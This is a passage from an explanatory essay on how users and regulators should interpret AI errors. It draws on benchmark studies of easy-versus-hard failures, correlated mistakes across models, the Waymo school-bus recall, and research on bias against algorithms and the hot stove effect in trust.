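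| Subject | Solves the hard version after passing the easy one | Solves the hard version after failing the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 83% | 66% |
| Following instructions | 81% | 39% |
| Mathematics | 93% | 78% |

Failing an easy question made a model more likely to fail the harder version, but in coding and mathematics it usually solved the harder version anyway. This is surprising, since the hard questions contain the easy ones. The mathematics figure is the least certain, because GPT-4 Turbo failed so few of the easy questions. Many of the failures were probably slips, which need not recur on the next question. In the mathematics cases that Yang and colleagues examined, GPT-4 used Thursday's figure where it needed Tuesday's, or started counting from day 1 instead of day 0. Failures to follow instructions seem to have been more persistent, perhaps because a model that can't keep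 to one constraint still can't when a second is added.

### Whether failures gather on questions that people find hard

Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that questions people found easy were generally easier for models too. But they found no level of difficulty low enough that users could rely on models to make no mistakes, or on people to catch them. Models that seemed able to add 50-digit numbers could get 3,913 plus 92 wrong. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher quoted in the Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, calls the mismatch between models' performance and people's sense of difficulty one of the main concerns about the models' reliability.

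*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. It used unusually good data on human difficulty, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. Those error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from problem to problem without extended reasoning and 18% with it, which correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42 between difficulty for students and difficulty for models. The correlation would usually be weaker for a single model, because averaging over many models removes much of the chance variation.

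The models failed more often on problems that students found harder, but failures on easier problems were also common. With extended reasoning, the models together solved 83% of the problems that at most half the students had failed, and 59% of those that more than three-quarters had failed. By those figures, about 27% of the models' failures were on problems in the first, easier group. These data are weaker evidence about absurd mistakes, because the exam's easiest questions have no published error rates.

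The best models' failures seem less closely related to how hard humans find a problem. When GPT-5.1 answered without extended reasoning, its error rate rose by 0.74 percentage points for each one-point rise in the students' error rate. With extended reasoning, it rose by only 0.14 points. This is partly because a model that fails only 7% of problems can't show a steep rise. Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4% of the problems, and its roughly two failures are too few to show a pattern.

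### Models with the same score

Two models with the same accuracy could still fail on different problems. To detect this, Park and colleagues introduce a measure called difficulty-aligned reasoning gain. They calculate the share of problems on which a model does worse than the students, and how much extended reasoning lowers that share. The gain is the drop among the hardest problems minus the drop among the easiest.

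At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 solved 94.1% of the problems and GPT-5.1 solved 93.2%, but GPT-5's gain was −4.0 percentage points and GPT-5.1's was +18.0. Park and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores can have nearly opposite patterns of failure.

It is less clear which of the two makes more mistakes on easy problems. The paper's opening illustration links a gain of +18 to a model that fails where people also fail. But by the formula, a positive gain means that extended reasoning helped most on the hardest problems. The gain also doesn't directly show which failures remain. Suppose a model without extended reasoning does worse than students on 80% of both the hard and the easy problems, and extended reasoning lowers this to 30% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Its gain is 50 minus 70, or −20, even though few of its failures on easy problems remain. The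 results do show that models with similar overall scores improve on different problems when they use extended reasoning, so a user can't tell from a model's overall score what kinds of mistakes it will make.

A model's settings can matter more than which model it is. GPT-5.1 solved only 8.8% of the problems when told to give just the answer. Of the 23 problems students found hardest, Qwen3-VL-32B solved none under that instruction and nine when it could write out a solution.

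Extended reasoning also occasionally makes models do worse. When it answered quickly, GPT-OSS-120B usually solved one problem that 38% of students had failed, but with extended reasoning it got the problem wrong in all five attempts. This pattern appeared on only 4 of the 204 easier problems, but the model's accuracy on all 339 problems also fell with extended reasoning, from 74.9% to 67.6%. Most other models did better with extended reasoning. Too little or too much reasoning can therefore cause the same failure on an easy problem, and the user usually sees only the wrong answer.

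### Other measures of difficulty

Other research on mathematics finds that problems that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, estimated the difficulty of 500 problems from the answers of 140 models. Their estimates generally rose with the difficulty level that human annotators had assigned, but there were exceptions, such as the geometry problems rated easiest.

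Wording also affects difficulty, perhaps differently for models than for people. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite competition problems to make them harder for other models. Accuracy fell even when only the phrasing, numbers or distracting details changed. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that such changes make no difference to people.

On word puzzles, what is hard for models matches what is hard for people less closely. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed some words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time. The pattern of difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people, though the two comparisons were not quite like for like. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports mismatches in the other direction,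 with GPT-5.6 Sol solving 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. The researchers found no single reason for its success.

The most negative result comes from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), which combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers. Hardy found no link between how hard a grading task was for people and how well the models did. Some of the easiest tasks for human graders were among the hardest for the models.

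The 890 results are weak evidence that no link exists, because they cover only ten grading tasks. The estimated effect of human difficulty was zero, but the range from −0.27 to 0.28 allows for a real link in either direction. Hardy also measured difficulty by how much human graders disagreed, and they may disagree because the marking rules are vague, which doesn't make a task hard in the way that a long calculation is.

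### Questions chosen because models failed them

SaliTrap, the benchmark of car-wash-like traps by Wu and colleagues, contains 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but can't work. In some, the tool lacks something essential (carrying water in a slotted spoon). Others involve the wrong setting (fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station), impossible timing (buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain) or a substitute that the rules don't allow (paying with a photograph of banknotes). To pass, a model must point out the problem and decline to go ahead.

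Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of 12 models and avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time, eight models were below 30%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, was at 8.8%.

Wu and colleagues selected the benchmark's requests to be difficult for models, so these scores don't mean that the best model misses something obvious in nearly half of its answers in general. They tried each request on a strong model, kept the natural-sounding ones it failed, and rewrote the ones it passed to make the trap harder to notice. When they had several versions of a request, they preferred those that caused worse failures. This selection may also distort the ranking, since a request that fools one model will probably fool closely related models too.

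Wu and colleagues say that resistance to these traps closely tracks general reasoning ability, but they infer this mainly from the order of the models. Some comparisons fit the claim, since Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 (44.5%) and GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 (41.2%). But DeepSeek's 2026 model V4-Pro avoided 14.4% of the traps, fewer than the company's 2025 model R1 (23.8%).

Even if they are right about reasoning ability, one failure is weak evidence of a model's ability. The best model fails 45.2% of these requests and the worst fails 91.2%, so the worst is only about twice as likely to fail as the best, while the best is about six times as likely to pass as the worst. In item response theory, these are hard questions for models, however easy they look to people, so a pass is stronger evidence than a failure.

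### Whether the missing knowledge is really missing

Wu and colleagues argue that models have the common sense these requests call for but fail to apply it. Models often identified the problem but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers and declined in only 27.1%. When the researchers retested cases like these from four models, pointing out the trap or asking about the relevant fact on its own, all four responded correctly more than 90% of the time.

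This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so they must have had some of the knowledge they needed, and pointing out the trap gives the answer away. The researchers didn't ask again when a model had never noticed anything wrong, which happened in 31.1% of Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of the answers from four other models.

A further experiment is more convincing because it covered the whole benchmark. Wu and colleagues gave two models a general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible, and both avoided substantially more traps. The instruction contained none of the missing facts, so the models must sometimes have had knowledge that they weren't using. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model that had merely become more suspicious would have scored better too. To rule this out, the researchers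 would have to check that the models still helped with ordinary requests.

If an assistant will make the same mistake tomorrow, failing to apply knowledge is not much better for the user than lacking it. But if the assistant has the knowledge that a car must be at the car wash, and the distance in the request led it to the wrong answer, the error is poor evidence that it lacks common sense in general and good evidence that it can be misled by irrelevant details. In every type of trap, the more irrelevant numbers a request contained, the more often models failed. A user who has seen one such failure therefore has reason to be careful with other requests that look like calculations.

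### Whether the trouble stays in one subject

Across the 19 models in ConsisEval, those that scored low in one subject tended to score low in the others. The same pattern holds across the types of trap in SaliTrap, where the 12 models rank in much the same order for noticing an inadequate tool as for noticing a substitute that breaks the rules, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

The best models differ more in their weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30.3% of the traps with an inadequate tool, compared with 52.8% for GPT-5.5. For traps with a forbidden substitute, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 63.1% and GPT-5.5 avoided 46.4%. A user who chose between the two models based on the first kind of trap would pick the one that does worse on the second.

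A test on a very different subject also reversed the models' order. Before the US midterm elections, a nonprofit had seven chatbots tested on questions about voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT, although the best Claude model had beaten the best GPT model on SaliTrap. The two tests may have used different versions of the models. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the ordinary website.

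In the same month as NPR's report, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof and the voting answers almost certainly came from different systems, so they don't show one model passing a hard test and failing an easy one. Still, the proof would not have been a good reason for a voter to trust a chatbot's answers about voting. If 14% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has about an even chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

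### What a user can infer from one easy failure

A user who knows they have one of the best models can't conclude from a failure on an easy question that it is bad at difficult work. According to the ConsisEval figures, such a failure should hardly change what they expect on hard problems in another subject. GPT-4 Turbo solved two-thirds of the harder coding questions whose easy versions it had failed. It also failed the easy versions of about one in eight of the hard coding questions it solved.

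The benchmarks do not directly test whether an assistant that fails one easy question is more likely to write a bad letter. The car-wash answer could lower a user's opinion of the letters only by lowering their estimate of the assistant's general quality, and 200 good letters are much better evidence. The car-wash answer is still a reason to be careful with other practical questions that leave a requirement unstated.

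The diagnostic view is stronger when the user doesn't know how good the model is. A company's customer-service chatbot might run on an excellent model or a very poor one, and its answer to one easy question can help show which. Suppose the model is either as good at easy mathematics as Claude 3 Opus or as bad as Llama 2 7B. A wrong answer to an easy question multiplies the odds that it is the bad one by 19. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that it is the good one by 2.8, so three in a row would more than cancel the failure.

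## Whether repeated machine errors deserve harsher judgment

If a company's chatbot has the refund policy wrong, it misinforms every customer who asks about refunds. A clerk who makes the same mistake misinforms only the customers they serve, and other clerks may get the policy right. This seems like a reason to judge the chatbot's mistake more harshly, even if chatbots and clerks are wrong equally often. If it is a good one, some of the extra harshness towards machines in the forecasting experiments may not be a bias.

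### What repetition changes

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer about refunds. If 1,000 clerks answer them and make mistakes independently, about 10 customers will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost always be between 2 and 20. If one chatbot answers them all and has a 1% chance of having the policy wrong, the expected number is also 10, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that everybody does.

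Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The error rate over $n$ independent decisions has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single decision. Correlation multiplies this by $1+(n-1)r$, because each decision tends to go wrong together with the $n-1$ others. The error rate is then as variable as it would be over a smaller number of independent decisions, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

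$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For 1,000 decisions with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/500.5, or about 2. Adding more decisions barely increases it, because it can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation.

Correlation also determines how much more likely a second error is once one has been found. If a share $p$ of decisions is wrong, finding one wrong decision raises the chance that another is wrong from $p$ to $p + r(1-p)$. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 1%.

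| Correlation | Effective sample | Expected errors | Standard deviation of the number of errors | Chance that a second decision is wrong, given one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 32 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 | 70 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 99 | 100% |

The expected number of errors is the same in every row. If 1,000 wrong answers are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one, the chatbot does no more harm on average than the clerks. The larger spread matters when each additional error does more harm than the last. A hospital may be able to treat ten people who took the wrong dose on the same day, but not 1,000, and the losses then have the fat tail described earlier. Repetition also makes checking less useful, since a second copy of the same model will probably miss the first copy's mistake.

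The size of $r$ depends on what the decisions have in common. Judging by Wunderlich's repeated runs, two copies of the same model would usually have succeeded or failed together on the car-wash question. But they might make almost unrelated mistakes when writing letters to different people.

### Whether different models err together

A user could escape a repeated error by switching to another company's model, but only if that model makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In Helm, a Stanford collection with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a collection of 349 models from Hugging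 Face, a platform for sharing models, the questions mostly had ten options, and the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

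These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong at once, which is what $r$ measures. Spiro (2026) comes closer to measuring $r$ in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined each error as the model's probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the effective-sample formula, asking all three models is like asking 1.2 independent forecasters.

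Many of the questions were older than the models, so the models may have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so outcomes that all three models had learned don't explain the result. The filter misses outcomes that only one or two models had learned, but those would make the models' errors less alike.

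A bigger problem is that the definition of an error includes misses by forecasters who made no mistake. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will always miss in the same direction by the same amount, so their errors will correlate perfectly. Some of the correlation between the models' errors must likewise come from outcomes nobody could have predicted, and people answering the same questions would show some of it too. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much more alike the models are than people are.

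Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a related objection to Kim and colleagues' results. Whether agreement looks excessive depends on the baseline, and random choice among wrong answers is a low baseline because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. When Jo and colleagues used item response theory to allow for this in the same two collections, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

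But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the question just looks hard, and the shared error isn't counted as excess agreement. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they saw almost no excess agreement, and it appeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, much as a convenient prior can justify almost any loss of trust. They conclude that some shared error in the Hugging Face collection is real, because the models fall into groups that match who developed them, but they can't tell whether the same is true in Helm.

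The car-wash question was hard for most models in early 2026, so a baseline that allowed for difficulty would have predicted that they would fail together. The reason they failed together hardly matters to a user whose assistant has just failed, because another assistant would probably have given the same bad advice. It matters more to someone considering replacing the models with people, because that won't help if the question is hard for people too.

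### Human errors have common causes too

The example of the clerks generously assumed that their mistakes were independent. They may all have been taught the wrong refund policy at the same training session. Doctors who follow the same outdated guideline make the same mistake in thousands of surgeries, and employers who share a prejudice turn away the same applicants.

In a large group, even a low correlation greatly reduces the number of effectively independent forecasters. At the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people, 1,000 human forecasters count as only 3 to 10 independent ones. That is still better than three models that count as 1.2, but much closer to the chatbot than to 1,000 independent clerks.

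Models may also have learned some of their shared errors from people. Spiro compared the topics on which the models and Metaculus's human forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". For questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. With only five topics, this could be due to chance, and for later questions the correlation was −0.28. If the early resemblance is real, people who replaced the models would make some of the same errors.

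A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows why repeated errors worry people who study hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. However, human recruiters don't rank at random. They would reject some of the same applicants, either because those applicants were unsuitable or because the recruiters shared a prejudice, so part of that 20% would probably have got no interview anyway.

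Another reply to the argument from repetition is that a developer can correct a flaw in every copy at once. A flaw that thousands of users encounter each day should also be discovered sooner than one clerk's misunderstanding, which may last for years. Both advantages depend on the developer finding the right cause.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In Texas and Georgia, as elsewhere in the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025.

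In August 2025 Waymo released a new version of its software, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new version changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. A car that had stopped for a school bus could therefore wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the flaw. The 100 million miles were not evidence about this flaw, because it appeared only with the new version.

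NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 17 October after a media report of a single incident in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the agency to Waymo. A police officer who catches one human driver passing a stopped school bus learns much less about other drivers.

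Waymo's engineers identified the flaw in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the flaw and no collisions. It is hard to imagine 3,067 human drivers all correcting a bad habit that quickly, but the ability to change every car at once had also spread the flaw.

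The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

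Someone counting incidents would see this as the autumn flaw again. But the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer, which correcting the software's calculation about blocking the bus could not have prevented. The other drivers' behaviour also shows that people can make the same mistake at the same time. Some may have followed the car in front, or not known that the law applied to them.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. That could be true even if the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the flawed version was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period since then has been much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next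 45, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.7. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, although a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a citation.

To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars meet stopped school buses. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for that number for each vehicle and for details of the remote assistants' role. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would also require the rate at which people pass stopped buses. Waymo's safety board looked at such rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give them.

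### Whether repetition is what people object to

Even if repetition justifies harsher judgment, people may be harsh for another reason. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether people are harsh towards whichever agent is not the usual one. In their first study, 594 people read about a college that used either human officers or an algorithm to review applications. The text described the college's usual method as ten years old, used by 85% of the field and essential to the system. Participants then learned that either the human or the algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. In the second study, 605 people read a similar story about factory inspection, in which the human or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

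The table shows how many participants still recommended the human or the algorithm that had made the errors.

| Task | Conventional method | Recommended the human after its errors | Recommended the algorithm after its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

Participants also rated how serious the mistakes were and how much continued use worried them, and Tariq and colleagues averaged the two ratings. On a scale from 1 to 6, the algorithm's admissions errors scored 0.78 points worse than the human's when humans were conventional, but only 0.31 points worse when algorithms were. Most of this change came from harsher ratings of the human, which rose from 4.23 to 4.60, while ratings of the algorithm fell slightly, from 5.01 to 4.91.

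If people judge algorithms more harshly because their errors repeat, they should be more concerned about failures in an algorithm that 85% of colleges use than in one that few colleges use, since its errors will repeat far more widely. Participants were no more concerned about the widely used algorithm, and they were more willing to keep it. Repetition may still explain part of the remaining gap of 0.31 points, but so could a general dislike of algorithms.

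Participants weren't necessarily irrational to pay attention to the label, because it carried information. They were choosing between a method that had just failed a test and an untested one. Ten years of widespread use is some evidence that an untested method works tolerably well, and replacing a method that a whole system depends on can be expensive. Both are sensible reasons to favour the conventional option. They are weaker reasons to excuse its errors, since a method can stay in use out of habit and a direct test is better evidence of its quality. The label also has no bearing on how serious it is to miss 16 of 30 students at one college. The study averaged the ratings of seriousness and concern, which made it harder to tell which of the two the label had changed.

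A better test of the argument from repetition would describe the decision-maker as an algorithm to everyone and vary only whether its errors are repeated. Researchers could tell some participants that every college uses the same algorithm, and others that each college has its own, with the same error rate but different mistakes. If people judged an error more harshly in the first case, repetition would be part of their reason.

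### What a user and a regulator should conclude

A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human taxi driver needs to know which is more likely to fail on this trip, and that doesn't depend on how many other cars share a flaw. If both are equally likely to cause the same harm, the fact that other Waymos would make the same error gives the passenger no reason to prefer the human.

Once an error has occurred, though, a passenger should respond differently depending on whether a Waymo or a human driver made it. If a friend's Waymo illegally passed a school bus yesterday, the passenger learns nearly as much as if they had been in the car, provided that the software and the situation are the same. If a human driver made the same error, the passenger would learn little about the next driver. A chatbot user can likewise learn from other people's screenshots if they show the same version of the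 same model.

Users should also put less faith in a second opinion from another AI. Suppose two assistants are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, that figure would fall to 91%. The correlation is invented, but the 60% is the average Kim and colleagues found in Helm.

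Some users make so many decisions with one assistant that it matters to them, too, whether its errors are isolated or repeated. An accountant who prepares 300 tax returns with the same software might recover from three unrelated mistakes a year, but not from the same mistake in all 300.

A regulator is responsible for every copy of a driving system. Suppose 3,000 driverless cars each meet a stopped school bus once per school day. After one filmed violation, the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that all of them have a flaw that makes them pass the bus 1% of the time. The regulator should then expect an average of 15 violations a day until someone fixes the flaw. A human driver who met one stopped bus per school day and passed it 1% of the time would commit about two violations in a school year. The regulator should act much faster against the fleet, even though no single car is more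 dangerous than that driver.

California's response to Waymo's freeway problems followed this logic. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. The department then barred all Waymo robotaxis from the state's freeways. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June for a similar problem, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

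Four incidents are a much better reason to restrict thousands of cars running the same software, at least until the company has corrected it, than to ban thousands of human drivers who had done nothing wrong. The ban was limited to freeways, where they had happened, so it did not treat the incidents as proof that the cars were unsafe everywhere.

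## Whether mistaken distrust corrects itself

While California bars Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, they can't build a better record there, but the state can at least ask the company for test results. A user who stops consulting an assistant usually gets no further evidence about it, and so doesn't find out if leaving was a mistake.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. They show that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. A user who overrates a tool keeps using it and learns that it is worse than they thought, but one who underrates it stops using it and keeps the low opinion. Denrell later used the effect to explain in-group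 bias and discrimination.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and the alternative is right 85% of the time. Users start out trusting the tool as if they had already seen it succeed 9 times and fail once, and they switch to the alternative once their estimate of the tool's accuracy falls below 85%.

| First error comes on | Trust after the error | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 81.8% | Leaves |
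| Second use | 83.3% | Leaves |
| Third use | 84.6% | Leaves |
| Fourth use | 85.7% | Stays |

The chance of at least one error in three uses is $1-0.9^3$, so 27% of users leave almost at once. Others leave later after a cluster of errors, and in the long run about half of users leave. Each user who leaves gives up five correct answers per 100 questions. Average trust, counting those who left, settles at about 87%.

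These users all applied Bayes' rule correctly, but a researcher who surveyed them would find that they trusted the tool too little and used it far too little, and might conclude that they had overreacted to errors. The earlier check, that a rational person's trust shouldn't fall on average, doesn't show that they made a mistake. It applies across tools that vary as much as the users expected, and these users all had the same tool.

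Users would prevent most of the loss by pooling their results. Ten users who each contributed their first three results would see their shared trust fall below 85% only if at least six of the 30 answers were wrong, and the chance of that is 7%.

Most people don't abandon a tool completely. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen five errors still bid about four-fifths as much for the tool as people who had seen one. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that beliefs still end up too low on average when a bad impression only reduces use. In his example, an option's payoffs average zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. After the extra trials, a first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average, while a first average of −1 shrinks only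 to −0.67. Over many learners, the final estimates average below zero, and about 59% of them are negative.

Learners who average their results ignore how few results they have. Denrell therefore also considers learners who follow Bayes' rule and face options that are equally likely to be better or worse than zero. Their beliefs are right on average, but in his two examples 53% and 58% of them end up thinking that their option is worse than zero. The average is still right because the pessimists have seen fewer results and so hold milder beliefs than the optimists. A poll that counts how many people distrust AI could therefore find a majority even if everyone had reasoned perfectly.

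The hot stove effect doesn't explain every case of distrust. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants saw the model's practice forecasts whether or not they trusted it, so their loss of confidence didn't come from having stopped looking at them.

### What another trial is worth

Users in the example had the right beliefs but followed a short-sighted rule, because they compared the two options only on the next question. For a user whose first answer from the tool was wrong and whose trust is now 81.8%, using it 20 more times would give them about 0.6 fewer correct answers on average than the alternative. If at least 18 of the 20 answers were right, their trust would rise above 85% again and they would keep using the tool. By their own beliefs, the chance of this is 41%.

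On average, the trial gives someone with 1,000 questions ahead about 19 extra correct answers, but a trial that long loses slightly more correct answers than it gains for someone with 40 questions left. So after the same error, one person can be right to stop using the tool while another with the same belief about it should continue. Where errors do serious harm, the user has to run the trial without acting on the tool's answers.

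People who react too weakly to evidence end up giving a tool a longer trial. Denrell and March point out that slow or imprecise learning makes people less likely to reject good options early but also prolongs their use of bad ones. Suppose users give each result only half the weight it deserves, roughly as participants did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. If the tool is right 90% of the time, 11% of these users leave it within six uses, compared with 29% of those who update correctly. If it is right only 70% of the time, the figures are 58% and 73%.

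### Seeing the result only after acting

A doctor who overrules diagnostic software may never learn whether it was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision-maker in this position. For each patient, she and a machine both judge whether a biopsy is necessary. She doesn't know whose judgment is better. She finds out who was right, and changes her opinion of the machine, only if she does the biopsy.

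Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of patients have cancer. A good version of the software flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy patients, and a poor version flags 80% and 20%. If the doctor has the good version and biopsies only the patients it flags, she will see 45 confirmed cancers and 95 false alarms among 1,000 patients. Each confirmed cancer is slightly more likely from the good version (a likelihood ratio of 1.125), but each false alarm is twice as likely from the poor one. Her trust therefore falls even though the software is good, because she counts the false alarms but not the 855 healthy patients it correctly left unflagged.

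As her trust falls, she returns to her own judgment. She then biopsies patients she suspects, including some that the software didn't flag, and sees how it did on both flagged and unflagged patients. These results suggest that she has the good version, so her trust recovers, she follows the software again and the cycle restarts. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she will waver forever over whether to trust a better machine if the condition is rare enough, but will learn that it is better if the condition is common enough.

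If the machine is worse than the doctor, the danger arises when the condition is common. Many biopsies then confirm the machine's advice, and she doesn't see the cancers it missed, so she may become permanently convinced that it is better than she is.

In this model, selective feedback alone never makes her permanently reject a better machine, but it does if she also counts the machine's errors too heavily, by a large enough factor. So a bias that experience would otherwise correct can become permanent when she sees only some of the results.

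The doctor also fails to use some of the evidence she has. In the example, the good version of the machine leaves 860 of the 1,000 patients unflagged, and the poor version would leave about 770. She could notice this difference without any extra biopsies. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if she also draws the correct conclusions from the unverified cases, she always learns which machine she has.

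### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Even complete feedback may not correct a mistake. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2022) tested whether experience corrects base-rate neglect, using the numbers from the earlier cab problem, where the right answer is 41%. Participants knew how many of 100 projects were successes and how often a test of a project was right. They then estimated the chance that a project with a positive test was a success. More than half at first ignored the base rate completely.

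They then went through 200 rounds, seeing each project's test result and whether it succeeded, with all past results listed on the screen. Their average estimate fell only from 64% to 54%. A second group never learned either figure and relied on the results alone. Its average estimate ended at 46%, closer to the truth than that of the first group, which had been given all the information needed to calculate the answer.

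The feedback didn't depend on what participants said, so the hot stove effect played no part. People who thought they had worked out the answer paid less attention. When Esponda and colleagues let participants lock in their answer and skip the remaining feedback, 4% of those who knew the figures watched all 200 rounds, compared with 34% of those who didn't.

Two small changes helped. Telling people after the first round that their answer was wrong brought the final average to 42%. Giving them a running table of how often projects with a positive test had succeeded brought it to 44%, even though they could have counted everything in the table themselves.

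A user who is sure that one absurd answer proved an assistant unreliable could similarly see many good answers without changing their mind. This experiment didn't test trust in AI, but if its result carries over, a visible tally of right and wrong answers would do more to correct mistaken distrust than seeing the same answers without one. The tally would have to include answers to the kind of question the assistant got wrong.

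### When the assistant is no longer the same one

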